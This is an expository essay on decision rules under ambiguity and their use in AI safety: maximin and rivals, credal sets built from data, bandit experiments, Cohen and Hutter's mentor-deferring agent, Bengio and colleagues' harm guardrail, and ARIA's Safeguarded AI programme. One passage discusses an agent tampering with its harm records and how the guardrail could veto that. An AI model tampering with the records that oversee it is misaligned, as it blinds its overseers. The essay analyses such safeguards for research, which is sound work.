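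An agent that consistently follows E-admissibility will behave much like an agent with a single prior, at least when it assigns definite probabilities to the decisions it may face. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far this approach differs from the view that a rational agent needs one prior but may choose it from a range.

### Between the best estimate and the worst case

Other rules let the agent give the worst case some weight without letting it decide everything. Leonid Hurwicz's rule, from 1951, scores an option by

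α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value).

At α = 1, this is maximin. At α = 0, the agent judges every option by its best case. In the three-option example, each bet scores 7 − 4α, so the agent prefers a bet to the sure 4 whenever α is below 0.75. Below 0.5, it also prefers either bet to the coin toss between them, so it will give up some payoff to avoid a hedge.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed, compares each option with the best one available under each distribution. The agent chooses the f that minimises

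max over P in C of (max over g of E_P[g] − E_P[f]).

When all three options are available, the sure 4 has a maximum regret of 3, because at p = 0.3 or 0.7 one of the bets is worth 7. Each bet has a maximum regret of 4, so the agent takes the sure 4. If the bet against H is unavailable, the bet on H has a maximum regret of 1, and the agent takes that bet. Adding an option the agent doesn't choose can therefore change which of the other options it takes.

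Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that a rational agent may violate standard conditions of consistent choice, although many theorists count such violations as a defect. He argues that an agent facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, and that robustness depends on the menu of available options.

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity rule. The agent gives each model P_i a weight μ_i and scores an option by

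Σ_i μ_i φ(E_{P_i}[f]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected value under the weighted average of its models. If φ curves downward, low expected values count for more than high ones. Take equal weights on p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, and let φ(x) = −e^(−ax). With a = 0.1, the agent values either bet as much as a sure 4.80 and takes a bet. With a = 1, the figure is 3.67 and it takes the 4. As a grows, the figure approaches 3, the maximin value.

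This rule is attractive because it separates the agent's beliefs about its models, represented by μ, from its dislike of ambiguity, represented by φ. However, it requires a probability distribution over the models, and one of the main reasons for using a set was that the agent lacked grounds for such a distribution.

Variational preferences, an idea of Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini, let nature choose any distribution but add a penalty for implausible ones:

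V(f) = min over P of (E_P[f] + c(P)).

Maximin is the special case in which c is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences instead start from one reference model Q and set c(P) = θ D(P‖Q), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minimum then has a simple form:

V(f) = −θ ln E_Q[e^(−f/θ)].

With p = 0.5 in the reference model and θ = 10, the bet on H has a value of 3.80, so the agent takes the sure 4. Nature lowers the probability of H to about 0.27, which makes the bet worth 2.69, and the penalty adds back 1.11. With θ = 20, the same deviation carries a larger penalty, so the bet's value rises to 4.38 and the agent accepts it.

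Under this rule, unlike under maximin, the size of the stakes matters. If all the payoffs shrink to a tenth and θ stays at 10, the bet is worth about 0.49 and the sure payoff is 0.40, so the agent takes the bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom rules out such a reversal, so variational preferences require only a weaker version of it. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting θ so that the worst-case model would be hard to distinguish from the reference model with the data available. That gives θ a statistical meaning, though someone must still decide how hard the two models should be to tell apart.

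The rules compare as follows on the original menu of three.

| Rule | Choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The sure 4 | Independence |
| Maximality | Any of the three | Ordering |
| E-admissibility | Either bet | Ordering |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | Either bet | Independence |
| Minimax regret | The sure 4 | An ordering that stays the same when the menu changes |
| Smooth ambiguity, a = 1 | The sure 4 | Independence |
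| Multiplier, θ = 10 | The sure 4 | Independence |

### Rules for an agent that distrusts its whole set

Maximin protects an agent only against distributions in its credal set. If the true probability of H is 0.1, an agent that has considered only values from 0.3 to 0.7 overestimates the worst case of betting on H, just as an agent with a single prior might. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci address this in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Their agent has a set C of models that it takes seriously, and it also guards against distributions near the set:

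V(f) = min over P of (E_P[f] + λ × min over Q in C of D(P‖Q)).

The penalty grows as nature picks a distribution further from the closest model in C. With λ = 10, the value of the bet on H falls from 3 to 2.10, and the distribution nature picks gives H a probability of about 0.14, well outside the original interval. As λ grows, the agent trusts its set more, and the rule approaches maximin.

The protection does not cover unforeseen disasters that every model in C treats as impossible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that Q rules out, so nature can never choose a distribution that includes such a disaster, however small λ is.

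Setting λ is also a problem if the agent must do it before seeing how well its models perform. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Giacomo Lanzani gives the agent a prior over its models and makes it worry more about misspecification when even the best model explains past observations poorly. If such an agent considered only 0.2 and 0.7 as a coin's chance of heads and then saw 50 heads in 100 flips, it would still favour 0.7, but it would hedge because 0.7 fits badly.

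Lanzani proves that the agent's long-run behaviour depends on whether its models include the truth and on how quickly it becomes dissatisfied with them when they fail to explain the evidence. It may end up maximising expected value, using a multiplier rule or using maximin. It may also never settle, because its actions affect what it observes, which in turn affects how much it trusts its models.

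## What safety does worst-case planning guarantee?

An agent that follows the maximin rule gets a floor under its expected payoff. Let P* be the true distribution and f the agent's plan. If P* belongs to the credal set C, then

E_{P*}[f] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[f],

because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members. The maximin plan has the highest such minimum, so any other plan does no better than this floor under at least one distribution in C.

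The robot that puts the chance of a worn ramp between 0.1 and 0.6 takes the long path, which has a worst-case value of 7. On average, the long path yields 0.4 more per trip than the ramp if the chance is 0.6, and 1.6 less if it is 0.1.

The floor applies to an average, so a plan can satisfy it and still occasionally end in disaster. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines credal sets with conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. A plan that loses 100 with probability 0.01 has an average loss of 1, but its conditional value-at-risk at τ = 0.05 is 20. This measure is itself a worst case over a set of models, since it equals the highest average loss under any distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by at most 1/τ. In tests on classification, on shifted data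 and in reinforcement learning, the combined method avoided catastrophic decisions and reduced average performance only slightly.

### When the floor holds

The worst-case floor is valid if at least one model in the set gives the chosen plan an expected value no higher than its real one. This condition is weaker than realizability, which requires the set to contain the true model. The robot's designers may misunderstand how ramps wear out and still have a valid floor, provided their set allows slips to be as common as they really are.

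If the set narrowly misses the true model, the guarantee weakens only slightly over a short plan. If payoffs lie between 0 and 10, and some member of the set is within 0.01 of the true probability of every event, the plan's expected payoff is at least its lower expectation minus 0.1. Over long plans, small errors accumulate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a policy proven safe relative to a model that has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

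The reward also has to be right. If the robot's payoffs count parcels but not damage to flower beds, a floor of 7 does not limit that damage. Widening the set of world models does not help, because every model uses the same faulty payoffs.

Finally, the worst case has to differ between plans for maximin to choose between them. Suppose the robot's designers add a model in which the yard floods and no parcel arrives by any route. Both routes then have a lower expectation of zero, and maximin permits either. The floor is still valid, but it no longer gives the robot a reason to be careful.

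### Building the set

Designers can ask experts for bounds on a probability, as with the worn ramp, but the robot's choice then depends heavily on the upper bound. If the chance of a worn ramp is q, the ramp is worth 9 − 4q, so the robot takes the ramp if the experts' upper bound is below 0.5 and the path if it is above. An expert who raises the upper bound to add a safety margin may therefore decide which route the robot takes without realising it.

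Data can supply the bounds instead. Löhr and colleagues use relative likelihood, which compares how well a model h explains the data with how well the best-fitting model ĥ does:

Λ(h) = likelihood of the data under h / likelihood of the data under ĥ.

The agent keeps every model for which Λ(h) is at least some threshold α. Under standard conditions and with enough data, the models it keeps form a confidence region, which would contain the true model in a known share of repeated samples. For a model with one unknown number, α = 0.147 gives about 95% coverage. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, the agent keeps every chance of heads from about 0.39 to 0.92. If the coin lands heads 70 times in 100, the range narrows to about 0.61 to 0.78, and the lower expectation of a bet that pays 10 on heads rises from 3.9 to 6.1.

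For neural networks, searching all plausible models would take too much computation. Löhr and colleagues instead count the training examples that resemble the case at hand, giving closer examples more weight. They then keep every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the local estimate is at most ln(1/α) divided by that count. The set is therefore wider for a patient unlike any in the training data than for an ordinary patient. The network's features determine which cases count as similar, so the set will be too small if the network overlooks an important difference.

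Building the set from data can also bring back the problem that sets were meant to solve. Suppose an agent considers only 0.2 and 0.7 as possible chances of heads for a coin that is actually fair. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the likelihood of 0.2 relative to 0.7 falls below any ordinary threshold, so the agent drops 0.2 and keeps only 0.7. It then overpays for bets on heads, just as the Bayesian agent did.

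Dangers nobody has yet met pose a different problem. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that much work on robust planning assumes error bounds on every transition. To learn these bounds from experience, the agent would have to visit every failure state it is supposed to avoid.

### Two bandit experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent that plans by lower expectation and updates by the infra-Bayesian rule, which keeps track of value in outcomes already ruled out. They tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward.

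In the interval bandit, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, and an adversary may be choosing them. The worst-case agent always pulls the second arm because its lowest possible probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. Its expected payoff per pull is at most 0.3 below that of the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm can fall 0.5 below.

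The comparison handicapped the Bayesian agents by making each one certain from the start that the truth lay at one particular corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the region would also choose the second arm, since the average reward probabilities are 0.5 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second. The experiment shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on a prior that the intervals do not supply, but an agent with a sensible prior does equally well. The worst-case agent also never learns here. If the first arm always gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4, the agent would keep choosing the second and average 0.3 less reward per pull.

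In the trap bandit, the agent can learn which of two arms pays better. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not start out knowing which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The worst-case agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. The benchmark for regret is the best policy for the true world.

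| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 1% prior on risk | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the worst-case agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that thought risk unlikely, and exactly as well as one with an accurate prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the agent with the bad prior. When most worlds were safe, the worst-case agent's caution greatly reduced its performance.

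The regrets fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off on 1% of pulls. If so, each pull of the arm with the trap adds 9.6 to the regret on average, and each pull of the inferior arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means that the worst-case agent pulled the inferior arm 99 times out of 100.

On the same figures, avoiding the higher-reward arm is worthwhile whenever the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%, the point at which 9.6 times the probability of risk equals 0.4 times the probability of safety. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher reward would therefore avoid it with a prior on risk of just 5%, even though the true share was 99%. Worst-case planning protects against designers setting that prior below 4%, which is a real danger when nobody has seen the trap go off, but a rough, cautious guess would have had much the same effect.

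Aryal and colleagues present their work as a response to misspecification, but in the trap bandit, every agent's hypotheses included the true world. The experiment therefore tests a badly weighted prior rather than a missing model. If the designers had never thought of traps, the worst-case agent's set would have contained only safe worlds, and the agent would have pulled the dangerous arm too. The agent also had no states to move between, so the experiment does not test planning over many steps.

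### An agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter want to protect against dangers that designers cannot list. Their agent begins with a prior over a countable class of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95, and finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. A larger β includes more models and makes the agent more cautious.

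Because such an agent would rarely explore, it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its best worst-case value is zero, so it asks for help when every plan looks equally bad instead of choosing arbitrarily.

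Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as some particular catastrophe. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a model that matches it until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, the two models make identical predictions, so evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities, c_E. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays in the agent's set. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

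1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world.

This is almost the same device as the dogmatic prior, in which a threat of zero reward kept AIXI on a fixed policy, but here the mentor offsets the harm. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

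Strong protection requires a β very close to 1. If the true world has a prior probability of 0.01 and μ_E is a thousand times less probable, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor acts first would raise the probability of the true world and allow a lower β. Complicated events have a smaller c_E, so a given β protects less well against them. Under the theorem, the agent also avoids unprecedented good events along with the bad, unless the mentor brings them about.

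The safety guarantee also requires the true world to be in the model class. Cohen and Hutter suggest using all computable models, which makes this assumption mild but the agent impossible to run. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that performance.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The mentor theorem holds because zero is the lowest reward in the agent's world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how much depends on that choice of minimum for agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses are computer programs. Some programs stop producing predictions partway through, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the agent's probabilities may add up to less than 1.

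When a hypothesis assigns probabilities that add up to less than 1, researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance. Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 1/4 to each of two possible next symbols, 0 and 1, and leaves the other half unassigned. The agent can form a credal set by distributing that half in every possible way, so the probability of a 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. A bet that pays 10 on a 1 then has a worst-case expected value of 2.5. If the agent instead rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, the bet's expected value would be 5.

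When rewards can't be negative and zero is possible, this worst-case value equals the value that AIXI already uses, so standard AIXI can be read as a worst-case planner with respect to its missing predictions. When zero is not a possible reward, treating missing predictions as death gives different values from treating them as ignorance. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst possibility the agent considers is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. The worst-case planner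 therefore chooses action 2, which may destroy it, because its set of possible outcomes contains nothing as bad as destruction.

Wyeth and Hutter say that reading missing predictions as ignorance does not by itself justify the worst-case rule, and that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. The worst-case value does have a technical advantage. For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate it ever more closely from below, which is not generally possible under the death reading.

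### Bounding the probability of harm

An agent can also plan for the worst case only when assessing harm and pursue its other goals by ordinary expected value. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of causing harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the highest estimate is always at least as high as the true probability, even if most of them give lower estimates.

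The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory in its plausible set if the theory's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. So if α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step and the highest estimate of harm in the set is an upper bound on the real probability of harm. With a prior of 0.01 on the true theory and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

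One experiment tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. The average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, one of 1,024 possibilities. The results cover 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With α near 0, the set of theories was large and the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averaged the theories' estimates.

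In a separate test without vetoes, the bound held more often at larger values of α than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate. The bound held so often overall because of less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less.

Even an accurate estimate of harm may not keep an agent safe over many steps. A guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many deaths when it permitted actions with a harm probability of up to 0.1. If every action carried the maximum permitted risk, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

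Bengio and colleagues also consider unreliable records of harm. One theory may predict actual harm and another only recorded harm. While the recording works, the two fit the data equally well, and a small enough α keeps both in the set. The guardrail can then veto a first attempt to tamper with the record if tampering is harmful under the theory of actual harm. Once the recording has failed, however, new data favour the theory of recorded harm. A set of theories about harm can therefore protect against some mistakes in the specification, but only if one of them defines harm correctly.

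Their open problems include limiting excessive caution, computing the posterior, and finding the most pessimistic theory fast enough to use while the agent runs. They also hope to drop the requirement that a single theory in the prior describe the whole world correctly.

### Imprecise models in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their design has a mathematical world model, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the system against both. The world model should handle ambiguity as well as ordinary probability and, where feasible, allow too many outcomes rather than too few. For example, it might give each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system meets the specification whichever behaviours people choose. Developers would then not need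 an accurate model of human psychology, although a set that let anyone do anything would rule out most useful plans.

Critics may object that the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI system could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans, that would be evidence that accurate models are possible. But even if a model is good enough for the system to plan with, people may not be able to inspect it and a verifier may not be able to use it. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

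The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple, then its director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The new director, Nora Ammann, issued a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that the first applications will be in cybersecurity. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely.

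ARIA's programme, which ends in late 2027, still aims to produce modelling languages that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and to extend verification from probabilistic models to imprecise ones. But ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety as closed.

Starting with software makes the coverage condition easier to meet, because engineers can state exactly which inputs a program permits. A proof that the program behaves correctly on all of them is a worst-case guarantee over that set. Engineers cannot specify the possible conditions as exactly for a power grid or a hospital, where Ammann hopes to extend such guarantees later. Ammann expects that, as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

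## Why does learning make such an agent want to change its plan?

The agent gets the floor that the maximin rule provides only if it carries out the whole plan. An agent that re-evaluates its options after each piece of evidence may abandon the plan partway through, and what it does instead can have a much lower floor.

### The urn in two steps

The agent draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives 10 and the game ends. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, then bets on black or red, again for a prize of 10.

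Before the draw, planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red or yellow, whose lower expectation is 6.67. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow, whose lower expectation is 3.33, so the agent plans to bet on red.

Now suppose the ball is not yellow, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution. If x is the initial probability of red, then

P(black | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + x).

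As x goes from 0 to 2/3, this probability falls from 1 to 1/3. The lower expectation is now 3.33 for a bet on black and 0 for a bet on red, so the agent bets on black. Judged from the start, this behavior has a lower expectation of 3.33 instead of the 6.67 the agent planned for.

The plan to bet on red looked safe because it also pays on yellow, and fewer red balls mean more yellow ones. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it loses that hedge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) models such reversals as a difference between two games against a bookie, who knows more in one than in the other. In the first game, the bookie must fill the urn before the draw and cannot hurt the plan, because a yellow ball has to replace every red ball left out. In the second, the bookie can wait until yellow has been ruled out, and would then leave out all the red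 balls. An agent that updates every distribution and then applies maximin again is in effect letting the bookie refill the urn after yellow has been ruled out.

A single prior never produces this reversal. Under any one distribution, the expected value of a plan is

P(yellow) × 10 + P(not yellow) × (expected value of the later bet, given not yellow).

The first term is the same for both plans under a single prior, so the bet that makes the better plan is also the better bet later. With a set of priors, the distribution that is worst for the whole plan may not be worst for the remaining bet.

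### Two principles that conflict

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its original plan when it reaches later decisions. It is consequentialist, in this literature's sense, if it bases each choice only on what can still happen.

An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices in the urn game can't both be consequentialist and always keep its plan. If a yellow ball pays nothing instead of 10, the better plan is to bet on black, whose lower expectation is 3.33, compared with 0 for red. So the best plan for the case "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid. A consequentialist agent ignores that payoff once it learns the ball isn't yellow, so it makes the same bet in both versions of the game and breaks its plan in one of them. To keep its plan in both, an agent has to take the payoff for yellow into account even after yellow is ruled out.

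Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this dependence on yellow. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, explains that the principle, together with Savage's way of updating preferences, is equivalent to consequentialism plus dynamic consistency. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are related. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, replaced the sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency and kept Savage's other axioms. They found that the agent must then have beliefs that fit a single probability distribution and update them by Bayes' rule.

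Siniscalchi's title refers to three things a theory of choice might offer: full freedom in how agents respond to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. A theory can have any two, or some of each, but not all three in full.

People who dislike ambiguity tend to give up dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) offered 157 participants bets on a card drawn from a bag of 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each hundred held 33 red cards and the same unknown mix of blue and yellow. Participants first chose one colour for odd cards and one for even cards. Choosing blue for one and yellow for the other wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards whatever the mix, against 66 for choosing red twice. Participants then learned whether the drawn card was odd or even, which left the number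 of winning cards unknown for a bet on blue or yellow, and chose again. Among the third or so who were averse to ambiguity, violations of dynamic consistency were roughly twice as common as violations of consequentialism. This is evidence of how people behave and doesn't settle which principle an agent ought to keep.

### Sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that each solution leads to behaviour that nobody would defend. One solution is for the agent to stick to its plan. Suppose that yellow pays 10 if the agent pays a fee before the draw, and nothing otherwise. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on black or red as before.

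With a fee of 3, paying and planning to bet on red has a lower expectation of 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. This is more than the 3.33 from keeping the money and planning to bet on black, so the agent pays and, if the ball is not yellow, bets on red. With a fee of 4, the lower expectation of paying drops to 2.67, so the agent keeps its money and bets on black. In both cases it has learned the same thing about the ball and has the same two bets to choose from, yet it bets on red if it has spent 3 and on black if it has spent nothing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that ignoring money already spent is one of the most basic lessons in economics.

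Siniscalchi answers that the fee affects only which plan is best before the draw and has no effect of its own afterward. Even if the fee is zero, an agent that sticks to its plans will bet on red when yellow pays 10 and on black when yellow pays nothing. The reply is correct, but the behavior is still odd because the agent's bet depends on the payoff for a ball it didn't draw. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' misgivings and prefers theories that keep consequentialism.

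### Dominated choices and refused information

An agent that keeps consequentialism will switch to black, and the outcome depends largely on whether it foresees the switch. A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best now and doesn't expect to abandon it. Suppose it can either take a free ticket that pays 10 on a black or yellow ball or pay 0.10 to play the two-step game. It values the ticket at 3.33 and the game, where it plans to bet on red, at 6.57 after the fee. So it pays the fee, and if the ball is not yellow it switches to black. It ends up gaining 9.90 on a black or yellow ball and losing 0.10 on a red one. Whatever the colour, it has 0.10 less than the ticket would have given it. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that such an agent is not rational.

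A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and treats them as fixed. It then picks the best of the plans it will actually follow. It knows that it would end up betting on black, so it takes the free ticket.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein then let this agent choose whether to learn. It can play the two-step game, or it can choose between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow without learning anything about the ball. If it stays ignorant, it will take red-or-yellow, worth 6.67. If it learns, it will switch to black, and the game is worth 3.33. It would therefore give up almost 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare it to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the available data. They find the result especially strange because theorists introduced ambiguity to represent a lack of reliable information, and that lack ought to make information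 more valuable.

Siniscalchi replies that the two options differ in more than information. The agent that stays ignorant also gets to act on its original preferences, so ignorance works as a form of commitment, and the agent gives something up to get that commitment. If it could bind itself to any plan, learning could never hurt, because it could choose a plan that does the same thing whatever it learned.

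To separate the two effects, Siniscalchi changes the game so that information is useful. The agent now bets either on black-or-yellow or on red alone. Without information, the better bet is black-or-yellow, which is worth 3.33. If the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and can commit in advance, it can plan to bet on black-or-yellow after "yellow" and on red after "not yellow". This plan wins on every red or yellow ball and is worth 6.67, so the information is worth 3.33 to an agent that can commit. An agent that can't commit will bet on black-or-yellow whatever it learns, which is worth 3.33, so it gains nothing from the information.

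*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for partial evidence. A constant policy, such as "always choose a", has the same lower expectation with the evidence as without it. So if the agent can keep to such a policy, the chance to learn cannot lower the best guaranteed value.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment, and they argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a craving that no argument will remove, whereas a set of priors is a tool for thinking that an agent can replace if it gives bad results. Siniscalchi replies that an agent who has reflected on its preferences and kept them has no reason to be ashamed of them. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011), he also derived sophisticated planning from conditions on an agent's preferences over whole decision trees.

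The critics' point seems stronger for a machine than for a person, because designers choose the machine's decision rule and could choose another. But they could also give the machine a way to commit to a plan in advance. Siniscalchi's reply does show that the agent refuses information because its earlier and later choices conflict, not because it dislikes information as such. The agent still loses out whenever it cannot commit.

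### Good's theorem

An agent with one prior has no such trouble. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule. If the evidence will reveal which of several events E is true, then

Σ_E P(E) max over f of E_P[f | E] ≥ max over f of E_P[f].

The left side is the value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, sum up the proof by saying that an average of maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. In a variant of one of their examples, a fair coin selects one of two urns, and a ball is drawn from it. The first urn has 8 black balls and 2 white, and the second has 2 black and 8 white. A bet wins 3 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is white. An agent that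 doesn't know which urn the coin selected should bet, for an expected value of 1. An agent that will find out before choosing can bet if the coin selected the first urn, where the bet is worth 2.2, and decline if it selected the second, where the bet is worth −0.2. Its expected value is 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1.

Evidence is "free" if getting it changes neither the available options nor the value of their outcomes. Being told the end of a novel is not free in this sense, because it changes the value of reading the novel. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists dynamic consistency among the theorem's other conditions, and an agent that reapplies maximin after each update does not satisfy that condition.

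### Dilation

In the urn example, the evidence at least gives some information about the colour of the ball. Evidence can also widen a set of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight. An event H has a probability p somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and has nothing to do with the coin. A reliable witness then reports that the coin landed heads exactly if H happened. The chance of heads together with H was 0.5p, and the chance of tails without H was 0.5(1 − p), so the report had a probability of 0.5 in total. Therefore

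P(heads | report) = 0.5p / 0.5 = p.

The agent's probability of heads has widened from 0.5 to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. If the witness had instead reported that the coin landed heads exactly if H didn't happen, the probability of heads would be 1 − p, which covers the same interval. The agent knows in advance that it will hear one of these two reports and that either will leave it less certain about the coin, an effect statisticians call dilation.

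Dilation can change decisions. Before the witness reports, a bet that pays 10 on heads is worth 5, and an agent using maximin prefers it to a sure payment of 4. After either report, the bet's lower expectation is 3, so the agent takes the sure 4. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to 1 not to hear the witness.

The loss from updating can be large. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers an agent that knows how common something is but nothing about how it relates to an observation. Suppose the agent knows that 10% of patients have a disease, but not what a test result indicates about it. If it ignores the test and always predicts "healthy", it is wrong 10% of the time. If it updates every distribution on the result, its probabilities of disease range from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, it then guesses by tossing a coin and is wrong half the time.

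The philosopher Roger White treats dilation as a sign that something is wrong with sets. He argues that if the agent knows its probability of heads will soon be the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, it should hold that interval now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that each distribution in the set meets the usual requirement, since its probability of heads now is the average of its probabilities after the two reports. The two reports also leave the agent with different sets, even though the intervals match. Under a distribution with p = 0.7, the first report is evidence for heads and the second is evidence for tails, and under a distribution with p = 0.3 the reverse is true. The agent's wider interval reflects its uncertainty about which way the evidence points. This seems a good defence of dilation as an account of belief, but it doesn't stop the agent from giving up a bet worth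 5 for a payment of 4.

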